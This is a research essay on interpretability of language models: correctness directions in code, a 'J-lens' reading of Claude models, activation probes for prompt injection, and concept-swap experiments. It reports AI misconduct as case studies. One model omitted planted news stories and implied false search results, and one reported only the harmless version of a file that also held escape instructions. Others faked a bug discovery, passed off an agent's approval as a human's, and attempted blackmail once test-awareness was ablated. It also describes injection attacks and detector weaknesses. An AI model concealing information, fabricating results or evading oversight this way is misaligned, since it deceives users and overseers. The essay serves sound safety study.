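Bugs that produce no error message would distinguish between the two explanations. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. An LLM wrote a function that should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, but it checks the odd positions instead. Python counts positions from 0, so for the list [3, 4, 5] the right answer is 3 + 5 = 8. The faulty function checks only the 4, which is not odd, and returns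 0 without an error message. If the J-lens still gave "ERROR" while a model read this function, an expected error message would be an unlikely explanation.

### Directions for correct and incorrect programs

Since 2024, researchers have moved from studying single features to using benchmarks with hundreds of programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. Many of the wrong programs in these benchmarks run without an error message but return the wrong result.

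*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports autoencoder directions that detect incorrect programs with an F1 score of 0.821. This score combines precision P, the share of flagged programs that really are wrong, with recall R, the share of wrong programs that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The result is less impressive than it looks if most of the programs are wrong. If 70% are wrong, a detector that flags every program has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82.

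Steering towards correctness fixed only 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. This is not surprising, because a direction that represents "this is wrong" need not contain the information required to fix the program. The paper suggests steering only when the detector expects an error, or using the detector to alert human reviewers. Its directions came from base models and still worked after instruction tuning, so models seem to learn them from predicting text. By contrast, the base model lacked the "unsafe" reading for the Tylenol dose.

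Ribeiro and colleagues looked for correctness directions without an autoencoder in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In an earlier study, a team also led by Ribeiro paired each problem's reference solution with a failing program written by an LLM and derived a direction from the differences between their activations. To test the direction, the team used it to score four candidate programs for a problem and checked whether the correct one ranked first. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, while the direction's best results were between 41% and 63%, depending on the model and benchmark.

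The follow-up study tried 576 configurations, varying the method, the prompt, the tokens used, the data and the model. The earlier team had used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the differences between paired programs vary most. The alternative is the difference of averages. To see how they differ, suppose an activation has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and four pairs of programs have these differences:

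(1, 4), (1, −4), (1, 5), (1, −5)

The average difference is (1, 0), which is the direction for correctness. Principal component analysis first subtracts this average, leaving only the differences in length, so it returns (0, 1), the direction for length. But if the correct program were 4 units longer in every pair, the average difference would be (1, 4), which mostly measures length.

The difference of averages worked better overall. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks that use external libraries, one version was best for all four models. That version averaged the activations over all the program's tokens and used a prompt that did not mention correctness. The table gives the share of problems for which the correct program ranked first.

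| Model | Original method, fitted on BigCodeBench | Best method, fitted on BigCodeBench | Best method, fitted on artificial problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 73.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 40.8% | 77.4% | 16.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 40.5% | 71.2% | 18.7% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 39.6% | 74.8% | 28.4% |

The last column shows that the result is fragile. There, the researchers fitted the direction on LLM-generated problems and tested it on BigCodeBench, and accuracy fell to roughly chance or below. An accuracy as low as 16.3% means that the direction tended to score wrong programs higher than correct ones, so it probably captured some other property that is more common among the wrong programs in BigCodeBench.

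Transfer worked better between similar problems. MBPP+ is a collection of basic Python tasks, and HumanEval is a set of 164 short, self-contained problems. On HumanEval, directions fitted on MBPP+ identified the correct program for 79% of problems in Qwen and 71% in OpenCoder, compared with 75% and 65% for directions fitted on HumanEval itself with the same method. On BigCodeBench, where code depends heavily on libraries, the method that had been best there reached only 36–41% in the other three models when fitted on MBPP+. Some other methods did better, reaching up to 60% in Mistral, but the best method varied by model.

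A direction fitted on such pairs may partly detect the code's style or who wrote it. In the example with the odd positions, the reference solution is a single compact expression, while the faulty program is a loop with longer variable names. An LLM wrote the failing programs and the reference solutions came with the benchmark, so the pairs also differ in authorship.

To control for this, Ribeiro and colleagues made small changes to correct solutions, such as replacing "==" with "!=" or deleting a statement. They used 20 kinds of change and kept only the versions that failed the tests, which left 27,928 faulty programs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. Each faulty program had the same style as its correct version and differed in little besides the bug. They also had a larger model rewrite the faulty programs with a different structure, and kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same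 way as the original. A direction that relies on variable names or length should do badly on these programs.

On BigCodeBench, the new directions separated held-out pairs of this kind with high accuracy, so a direction can detect more than style. But this accuracy did not transfer to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs, and the cleaner pairs did not improve that ranking.

One possible reason is that artificial bugs differ from the mistakes LLMs make. Changing one operator in a good solution leaves a token that doesn't fit its surroundings, whereas a program based on a misunderstanding can be consistent throughout. The new directions may therefore detect tokens that look out of place, in which case surprise could again be the explanation. One test would be to compare how well the directions detect bugs that leave an unlikely token and bugs that leave a likely one.

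### A difficult problem or a faulty program

A direction can also predict failure without detecting any bug, if it represents how hard the problem is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) provides direct evidence that models contain such a signal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone also predicted this better than chance, but the probe's signal remained after correcting for length. The model had not yet written any code, so the probe must have detected something about the problem or the model's chances of solving it.

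Difficulty can make a bug detector look excellent. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which one passes. A detector gives every program for the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every program for the hard problem 0.1. We can compare each of the 10 passing programs with each of the 10 failing ones, which makes 100 comparisons:

- In 81, the passing program is for the easy problem and the failing one for the hard problem, so the detector is right.
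- In 18, both programs are for the same problem and have the same score, which counts as half right.
- In 1, the passing program is for the hard problem and the failing one for the easy problem, so the detector is wrong.

The AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the detector cannot distinguish a good program from a bad one for the same problem.

Campos and colleagues found much the same pattern in two larger open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Predictors of whether a program is correct transferred fairly well between BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles, largely because they identified problems that the model tends to fail. The predictors had only limited success at ranking programs for the same problem.

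This objection doesn't apply to Ribeiro and colleagues' results, because their four candidates all address the same problem. But differences in authorship may have helped their directions. In Campos and colleagues' experiments, the same model wrote all the programs, so comparisons within a problem hold both difficulty and authorship fixed. The limited success under these conditions is a reason to doubt that the models have a strong, general direction for "bug" that a simple readout can find. It doesn't rule one out in Claude, a different model that researchers examined with different methods.

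*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that probes overfit easily, so the recommended practice is to keep them simple and compare each one with a control. Related work gives some reason to think that probes can find more than shortcuts. Jin and Rinard trained a model on small programs that move a robot around a grid, and linear probes on its activations recovered the current and future states of the running programs. A model that tracks what a program will do has the information it needs to notice when the program goes wrong.

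### When someone asks whether the code works

Haiku's continuation "return d" doesn't show that the model was concealing the bug. It was completing a function, and programmers rarely interrupt one to note that it will crash. We can only tell whether a model fails to report a bug it represents by asking it about the code.

Campos and colleagues showed each model a problem and a program the model had written, and asked whether the program was correct. The model had to answer with one word, Yes or No. The researchers then tried to predict from the model's activations whether this answer was right.

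Whether a model judges a program to be correct is a different question from whether the program is correct, and the difference matters for claims about hidden knowledge. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 programs. A probe that copies its judgments will also be right about 80, without containing anything the model failed to report. Campos and colleagues cite evidence that probes trained to detect correctness can track the model's judgment instead. Only programs that the model misjudges can show whether its activations contain more information about correctness than its answers do.

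To find the part of the activation that controls the verdict, the researchers used a method called distributed alignment search. It copies part of the activation from one judgment, the source s, into another, the base b:

h_new = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

The columns of R define the part to copy, and training adjusts them until the model outputs the source's verdict on the base input. Suppose the base activation is (−2, 5) with the verdict No, and the source activation is (3, 1) with the verdict Yes. If R selects the first number, the new activation is (3, 5). If the model then outputs Yes, the first number controls the verdict, at least for this pair.

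The researchers then trained a probe on this part alone to distinguish Yes from No. They measured how far the probe's probability was from 1/2, on the assumption that a clear internal verdict is more likely to be right. In Qwen3-Coder, this distance predicted the reliability of the verdict better than the probability of the model's answer did, with an AUC 0.11 higher. When they trained the probe on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in another, the advantage was still 0.09. The training and test programs were written for different problems, so the probe could not rely on having seen the same task in another language.

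Qwen3-Coder's activations therefore contain some information about its mistakes that its one-word answer does not fully express. The advantage was not consistent in gpt-oss or across benchmarks, so it may be peculiar to one model. The intervention changes the verdict, but it doesn't prove that the copied part represents a bug. The researchers intervened at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, where a direction for the word "Yes" would have the same effect. In Qwen3-Coder, the copied part probably contains more than a direction for "Yes", since it did better than the answer's probability.

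In the earlier study, Ribeiro's team found a similar gap in the smaller models. The correctness direction distinguished right programs from wrong ones more accurately than either token probabilities or the confidence ratings the models gave when prompted. In the example with the odd positions, the direction ranked the correct program above the faulty one, but neither confidence measure did.

The researchers needed labelled programs to find the direction, and the model has no such labels when it answers. A probe can recover information that the model's remaining layers may be unable to decode, a caution that *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) repeats for code. Finding the direction therefore doesn't establish that the model knew about the bug and failed to mention it.

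Some failures to report a bug may also come from the judgment itself. Campos and colleagues cite findings that models favour their own programs and that their verdicts can change when someone renames the variables. Renaming variables does not change the bug, so a verdict that depended only on a stable concept of the bug would stay the same.

The J-lens reading still lacks an experiment that removes the "ERROR" direction and checks whether Sonnet 4.5 changes its answer when asked if the function has a bug. The answer might not change. In another version of their experiment with Spanish passages, Gurnee and colleagues inserted a French sentence and asked whether the language switched partway through. The model still noticed the French sentence after they swapped "Spanish" for "French". So the model can notice that something does not belong without using the concept that the lens displays, and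 the same could be true of bugs.

Anthropic trained a model to produce subtly sabotaged code. According to Anthropic's summary, the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the model's response to ordinary coding requests, before it had written any code that could contain a bug. These words appeared even when the output looked unremarkable. An unmodified model showed nothing similar. The words are evidence of a trained tendency to deceive, but a reader would still have to inspect or run the code to find out whether it was faulty.

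## Search results flagged as a prompt injection

A model that searches the web reads text by strangers as well as its user's request. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that both arrive in one sequence of tokens and pass through the same layers, so the architecture has no firm boundary between instructions and other material. Attackers exploit this. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a crafted email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything.

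A model that recognizes planted text can ignore it and also warn the user. In the case Gurnee and colleagues examined with the J-lens, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored the text but didn't warn the user.

### The missing news stories

The conversation comes from a safety test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which an AI auditing agent played both the user and the search tool. Anthropic's system card for the model (2025) includes the transcript. The system prompt told the model that it could search the web and that the user would not see the results. The user asked what the model would most like to look up, and it chose recent progress in interpretability.

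The auditing agent returned made-up news stories under the names of real publications. One reported that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Another described a leaked recording in which the company's chief executive defended "necessary pivots". The model's answer mentioned none of this and described research as progressing in interesting ways, with circuits and steering as examples.

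Gurnee and colleagues describe this as reporting invented progress, while Anthropic's system card describes it as a false summary based on the model's existing knowledge of the field. Circuits and steering are real areas of research, so the false part is mainly the suggestion that the search had found them. According to the system card, the model was an early snapshot of Opus 4.5, and the incident was one of two such omissions that Anthropic noticed during training. In the other, the auditing agent made a formatting error that showed the model two versions of a file, one with harmless advice and one with instructions for escaping containment. The model told the user only about the harmless version.

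Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at a position inside the fabricated search results. The top words were "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison", along with the Chinese character for "fake". The published excerpts read like ordinary news and contain none of these words, so the words are unlikely to be repeated from the text. The six examples for Sonnet 4.5 also include a prompt with suspicious search results, so this kind of reading is probably not limited to one snapshot.

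The user then asked whether the model had not seen the results. At the question mark, the lens gave "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as a turn towards candour. These words are harder to interpret than the first reading, because the user was in effect accusing the model of hiding something, and words about honesty go with such an accusation whatever the model is about to do. They could also be predictions of the model's reply, since an apology would probably contain some of them. Either way, they appeared only after the user had noticed the omission.

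### Features for holding back

Anthropic had already examined the same transcript with a sparse autoencoder of about 3 million features, trained on the middle layer of an early snapshot. A feature for prompt injections was active on the search results. Just before the answer, a feature for ignoring prompt injections became active and stayed active as the answer went on, along with a feature for fake explanations. Another active feature represented holding back one's true thoughts.

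The autoencoder and the J-lens therefore both indicate that the model represented the results as an injection while reading them. If the autoencoder's labels are right, the model also represented the omission in its own answer as a kind of concealment before the user objected.

Anthropic found the same combination in several transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. In one, the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. The company suspects its own training is responsible, because some training environments teach the model to ignore malformed or suspicious tool outputs. Silence can be the right response to an instruction like the one about capital letters, since the user loses nothing. But with the news stories, the user had asked what the model would find, and an honest answer would have been that the search returned stories that looked fabricated.

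Researchers had the model continue the transcript in other voices to get its own assessment of the conversation. One continuation, written as the user's next message, identified the user as a researcher who had planted the stories. Of 30 continuations written as an analysis of the conversation, 12 mentioned that the silence could count as uncooperative or deceptive. This shows that the model could recognize the problem when given the whole conversation, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represented while it was answering.

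None of these experiments removes the model's suspicion to see whether its behavior changes. In the system card, Anthropic writes that recognizing the injection may have informed the model's decision to leave out the stories. Gurnee and colleagues state that it led the model to omit them, but they report no intervention to support this. A direct test would ablate the directions for "fake" and "injection" while the model reads the results, then check whether it tells the user about the stories.

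### Injection or fakery

Treating the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection" as one concept is risky because "prompt" is common in J-lens readings. For example, the lens gave "code", "request" and "prompt" when a model with no implanted goal was about to write an ordinary credit-card validator. Nearly all the evidence for prompt injection specifically therefore comes from "injection", with a little support from "poison", since "fake", "false" and "fraud" would fit any forgery.

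Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text in a tool output containing a request for the model to do something other than what its user requested. The published excerpts of the stories contain no requests, so they are an injection only in the broader sense that someone planted them to manipulate the model.

The reading could depend on whether the text contains a planted instruction or on whether its content is made up. Researchers could separate the two with four versions of the same search results, one for each combination. A narrow concept of injection should be active on a true report with a planted instruction and inactive on a made-up report without one, and a concept of fakery should do the opposite. The Opus case is a made-up report without an instruction, and words related to both injection and fakery appeared.

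The autoencoder also suggests that the model groups the two together. The passages that most strongly activate its "prompt injection" feature are messages from users trying to override the model's instructions, but the feature was also active on news stories that give no instructions. However, an autoencoder can merge concepts that usually occur together, and training examples of injections may well have contained a lot of made-up material.

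The word "fake" alone in a reading doesn't show whether the model is faking something or is the target of someone else's fakery. In the Opus 4.5 case it was the target, but in two other sessions the model did the faking. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" at the word "add". In the other, the model had a subordinate agent approve an action and then used the approval as if a human had given it. The lens gave "fake" and "fraud" while the model was composing the message.

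An active deception feature may not indicate deception. The Opus 4.5 system card describes a feature for fraud and deception that makes the words "fake", "false" and "disguise" more likely. It is active on descriptions of scams, but also when someone asks the model to play a human character, even in harmless roleplay. Anthropic cannot rule out that the model regards such roleplay as deceptive, but the model may only be checking whether the roleplay is deceptive.

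The feature that looked like a detector of technical prose, but whose J-lens words were "fake" and "fraud", also represents a broad concept. It was active on hoax science papers and on the staged blackmail scenario, where it peaked on the standard phrases of the invented emails. These texts share little vocabulary, so the feature is more general than a detector of either. Its J-lens words also include "legitimate", which suggests that it may represent doubt about whether something is genuine rather than a firm judgment that it isn't.

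Judging from one transcript, my best guess is that Opus 4.5 represented the stories as fabricated and probably as planted. There is less evidence that it has a separate concept for injected instructions. The difference matters in practice because a model can't tell whether a news story is true from how it reads. If Anthropic really had closed its interpretability team after the model's training data ended, true reports might have looked just as suspicious, and the user might not have heard about them either. A control with surprising but true search results would show how often this happens.

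### Removing the suspicion

Researchers did remove the model's suspicion that the blackmail scenario was fake. In that scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds out that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The J-lens gives "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model has written anything.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the fabricated-content feature, the model's output mentioned the test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. The drop may have been only because the model had become less likely to write words like "fake".

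A larger experiment also measured the model's behavior. The researchers listed 28 tokens that suggest an artificial situation, such as "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark", "mock" and the fragment "simul". Each had appeared among the top 20 tokens somewhere in the J-lens readings for six versions of the scenario. The researchers then ran each version 30 times with the directions for these tokens ablated in all the workspace layers and at every position.

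| | Unmodified model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The first row has the same weakness as the feature experiment, but to a greater degree, because it is hard to write "this is a test scenario" without the directions for "testing" and "scenario". The second row is better evidence because none of the 28 tokens is related to blackmail. Zero attempts in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, well below the 7% after ablation.

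The reason the rate went up is less clear. Removing 28 directions everywhere could have damaged the model's judgment in general, which researchers could test by ablating the directions for 28 unrelated words by the same amount. Nanda's objection also applies: a model that can't write that it is being tested will reason differently from then on. Researchers could separate silent recognition from its written form by ablating the directions only while the model reads the emails.

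After ablation, the model still refused in most runs and argued that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Its good behaviour in this scenario therefore depends only partly on recognizing that it is being tested.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the readings respond to how artificial a situation is. They gave each position a score based on two words:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

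The log-probabilities come from the J-lens and are averaged over the workspace layers. The researchers then rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations of Opus 4.6 so that the task stayed the same but read more like real use. The average score fell on all eleven, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. This is the same kind of evidence as changing the dose in the Tylenol message, and it suggests that the score probably doesn't reflect only the subject matter.

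The score is only moderately good at detecting tests, although it matches flags from natural language autoencoders fairly well. Twelve of sixteen evaluations scored higher on average than real coding sessions, and ten scored higher than real conversations. One source of error is that "fictional" can also appear when someone is discussing a novel.

### While reading or only when answering

The words "fake" and "injection" appeared while Opus 4.5 was still reading the search results. The Tylenol example suggests that such early assessments come from training a model to act as an assistant. In that example, the trained model's readings contained "unsafe" and "WARNING" partway through the user's message about the 8,000 mg dose. According to Anthropic's summary, danger words appeared in the base model only after it began writing its response. Both models gave similar answers, so the base model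 could use the information when it needed it.

The same difference appeared in ten messages in which users describe a hazard without realizing it, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. The researchers looked for "danger", "unsafe", "warning" and "toxic". In the trained model, these words were at or near the top of the lens readings during the user's message. In the base model, they typically didn't rank that high until the response, when they reached the top. Nine messages that mention a bereavement in passing gave a similar result for words like "sorry" and "grief".

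A base model reading a user's message has to predict what the user will write next. The user in the Tylenol example doesn't know about the danger, so a warning would be a bad prediction. A trained assistant no longer has to predict the user, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it uses the token positions in the user's message to prepare its own reaction. In Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens gave "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!" at the first word of the user's follow-up request, before the assistant's turn.

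The base model may still have represented the danger earlier, in a form that the J-lens can't read. The comparison shows when the model is ready to put an assessment into words, which can be later than when the information first exists.

An assistant doesn't write its search results either, so we might expect the base version of Opus to show fewer words like "fake" and "injection" while reading them. Running both versions on the same transcript would test this, along with Anthropic's suspicion that its prompt-injection training is responsible for these words.

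### Detecting injections from activations

If models form such assessments while reading, a monitor could use them before the model acts. Several groups have trained detectors on activations for this purpose. Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 as evidence that the company already runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

An early design, from Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues in *Get my drift?* (2024), uses the change in the model's activation when it reads outside material:

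Δ = h(after reading) − h(before reading)

The subtraction removes much of what depends only on the user's request. A linear probe on Δ, trained on harmless data with no attacks, did better than two existing detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Shields, which scored 0.974 and 0.988. On a separate set of about 13,000 examples with more varied and subtle injections, the probe did much better than Prompt Guard, whose score fell to 0.728. This is good evidence that the probe transfers to unseen kinds of injection, because it could not have memorized the wording of particular attacks.

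Later work moved to agents that use tools over many steps. Dong and colleagues trained probes to detect whether an agent had just read an injection, and reached AUCs of 0.93–0.98 on held-out data. Kale and Vishwanath show that a detector can reach such scores without any access to the model. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. A simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.91–0.98 from seven numbers about each conversation, such as the number of steps so far and the length of the latest tool output. These numbers are enough because the usual test takes its harmless examples from other moments of the same attacked conversations, and injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool output longer.

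To remove these clues, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with harmless cases at the same point in the same task. These were clean twins, which leave out the injection, and look-alikes, which keep its formatting but contain a harmless notice. They also tested harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained new probes on data that also included twins, look-alikes and attacks in plain text. The table gives the median share of cases each probe flagged across six open-weight models.

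| Test case | Usual training, familiar applications | New training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | New training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The usual probes flagged most of the harmless cases, but they still contained some information about the injection. In familiar applications, they ranked an attack above its clean twin 87% of the time, and the new training raised this to 98%. Part of the improvement comes from a better classifier, which reduced false alarms on clean twins from 80% to 59% even with the old data.

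When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, a million outputs contain 10,000 attacks. The usual probe flagged about 315,000 outputs per million in familiar applications, so at most about 3% of its alarms could be real. The new probe flagged about 74,000, which raises the limit to about 14%.

The new probes had mixed results on new applications. They still raised few false alarms, but they missed 42% of the plain-text attacks. With a stricter threshold taken from the training applications, they caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 80% for the usual probes. Their resistance to misleading formatting also carried over only partly to attack formats that had no harmless examples in training. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into those formats, the new probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications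 and 21% in new ones.

A simple text classifier trained on the same data did about as well as the probes at telling attacks from their clean twins. The probe did better mainly on plain-text attacks and in new applications, where its threshold carried over but the text classifier caught only 38% of the attacks that fooled the agent. Much of the task can be solved from the words alone, so success on this benchmark is limited evidence that a probe detects an abstract concept of injection.

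These benchmarks also consist of planted instructions. Gupta and Tembey cite *WAInjectBench*, a study of web agents in which existing detectors did substantially worse on attacks without explicit instructions or visible changes. The published excerpts of the fabricated stories about Anthropic had no instructions, so a detector trained on AgentDojo might well miss the stories.

### Recognizing an attack and resisting it

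Gupta and Tembey tested a probe based on the J-lens alongside four other methods, on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two open-weight models. They counted an attack as successful if the model's response followed the planted instructions. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen, failed attacks | Qwen, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks |
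|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens probe | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| PIShield (activation at the last prompt token) | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| Attention Tracker (attention to the user's task) | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.636 | 0.887 |
| Role Confusion (resemblance to a system message) | 0.631 | 0.822 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Dong and colleagues' exposure probe | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.615 | 0.855 |

The J-lens probe was better at detecting attacks that failed than attacks that succeeded. On Gemma, it was hardly better than chance at detecting successful attacks, which a monitor most needs to catch. A natural explanation is that a model usually resists text it represents as an injection, so the concept is often missing when an attack succeeds.

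The J-lens result may simply reflect what the model was writing, because the probe also used readings from the model's response, and a model that is refusing an injection is likely to be writing about it. PIShield uses only the prompt and shows the same pattern, so this can't fully explain both results. The failed attacks may also have been more blatant, and so easier both to detect and to resist.

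Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention has shifted away from the user's task, was best at detecting successful attacks on both models. To follow a planted instruction, a model must use information from it, whether or not it detects that the instruction was planted. The role measure concerns which speaker the model attributes the text to. In related experiments by Ye and colleagues, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model's representation of the planted text least resembled a user's message, and 70% when it most resembled one.

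Models don't always resist an injection they recognize. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and their probe had flagged it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but still failed to act defensively. Opus 4.5, by contrast, resisted the news stories without mentioning the risk.

Detecting injections and detecting successful attacks therefore require different training labels. *BASIS* (2026) measures how the planted text and the real instruction compete for each attention head, and trains one sparse probe to predict whether an injection is present and another to predict whether it succeeds.

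## An unspoken spider and a swapped country: whether the model uses the concept

Nobody removed "fake" and "injection" from Claude Opus 4.5's activations to see whether it would have told the user about the news stories. This kind of experiment is easier with short factual questions, because researchers know which concept the answer depends on and how the answer should change if they replace that concept.

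### From a spider to eight legs

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model could complete it in two steps, first identifying the animal as a spider and then recalling that spiders have eight legs. It could also have learned a direct association between webs, legs and the number 8, and answer without using the concept of a spider. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens in the middle layers, but a sentence about webs might bring "spider" into the J-lens even if the model doesn't use it to reach the answer.

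Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activation changed the answer from 8 to 6, which makes a direct association between webs and 8 unlikely. The sentence still mentioned webs, so such an association would have kept the answer at 8. To arrive at 6, the later layers had to look up the number of legs for whichever animal the activation contained.

A rhyme gives similar evidence. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap could have produced "light" just by making that word more likely, but "morning" is harder to explain this way because it wasn't part of the swap. The model seems to have chosen "morning" to lead up to the planned rhyme.

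Another prompt gave the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. According to the prompt, the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and answer with one letter. At the final full stop, the lens gave "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both versions mention both strategies, so an echo of the text would have produced the same words in each. Swapping these concepts between the versions changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. A disturbance that only favoured one letter would have changed the answer in only one direction.

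### Fifty questions and a control

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions. They replaced each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category, and counted a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded on 54% of the questions in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Chance would produce very few successes, because the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. The gap between 54% and 70% is only eight questions, so it is weak evidence that larger models depend more on such concepts.

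The failures are ambiguous because the model may have reached those answers in another way, or the J-lens vector may have been a poor match for the model's own concept.

The overlap problem from the Qwen replication could also explain the successes, because the vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8". Suppose each unit of "spider" contains 0.3 units of "8", and each unit of "ant" contains 0.3 units of "6". If "spider" has strength 3, the swap also removes 0.9 units of "8" and adds 0.9 units of "6", which might change the answer without the model looking anything up.

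If swapping "spider" for "ant" were just a weaker way of swapping "8" for "6", both swaps should start to work at the same depth. The researchers tried both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. On questions where the swaps succeeded, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. So in some layers the answer already depends on the animal, but the model has not yet computed the number of legs.

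The researchers ran this control only on Sonnet 4.5, so overlap may still explain the results for Qwen.

### 21, then 42, then 49

When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 around depth 71 on a scale of 0 to 100, 42 around depth 79, and the answer, 49, only in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues read 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart, so 71 and 79 are only two readings apart. The order is clear, but the changes between numbers may be more gradual than they look.

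They then tested the order without using the lens. To replace 21 with another number v, they averaged the model's activations over many calculations in which the first sum was v, subtracted the average for calculations in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. The answer should then become

2v + 7

With v = 30, for example, that is 67. Replacing 42 with v should instead give v + 7, or 37.

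Replacing the first sum changed the answer only around depth 71. Before that, the model had apparently not yet computed the sum, and afterwards it had already used it. Replacing 42 worked around depth 79, and replacing 49 worked only near the end. This is some of the best evidence in the paper because two methods that find their directions differently identify the same layers.

On Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used J-lens swaps to test what the model does with each number. Three of these swaps made the new answer the model's top prediction:

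| Swap | Calculation that should follow | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Replacing an intermediate result with 63 led the model to answer 70 or 133, depending on which result was replaced. A swap that only made the model more likely to say "63", or a number near it, could not produce this difference, so the model must have carried out the remaining steps using 63.

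In the prompt, "doubled" appears only as an asterisk and a 2. The model seems to have merged the two into a single operation before applying it.

The lens shows much less of the first addition. Swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had almost no effect, so the model probably adds them outside the J-space and only the result appears there. Swapping the final 7 had a partial effect. In the researchers' graph of how the named concepts influence one another, most of the influence on the answer came from parts of the activations that the lens does not name. The sequence 21, 42, 49 is therefore an incomplete record of the calculation, although the model does use those numbers.

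### One country, four questions

The experiments so far changed one answer at a time. According to Anthropic's summary, replacing "France" with "China" changed four: the capital became Beijing, the language Chinese, the continent Asia and the currency the yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one of these answers.

This experiment shows that several later computations use the same direction to identify the country. It doesn't test an unspoken concept, because the prompt names France.

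The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four members and four questions in each category. Each question was tested with all 12 ordered pairs of members, for a total of 192 trials, and the swap succeeded in 76 of them. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words in none of 48. Swaps between months sometimes succeeded, and swaps between animals rarely did.

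The swap's success depended on how strongly the original concept was present in the lens beforehand. The researchers measured this as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the relevant tokens. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The researchers suggest that swaps may have failed for numbers because the model calculates with small whole numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for the number words.

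Swaps of 21 and 42 worked in the arithmetic example, so some numbers do appear in the J-space. The model had computed those numbers, whereas the failed swaps involved numbers it had read in the prompt (4, 17 and the number words). Perhaps a number from the prompt goes straight into the computation that needs it, while a computed result has to be available for whatever comes next. This is a guess from a few examples, but it would be easy to test by comparing "three" in a prompt with a three that the model has to work out.

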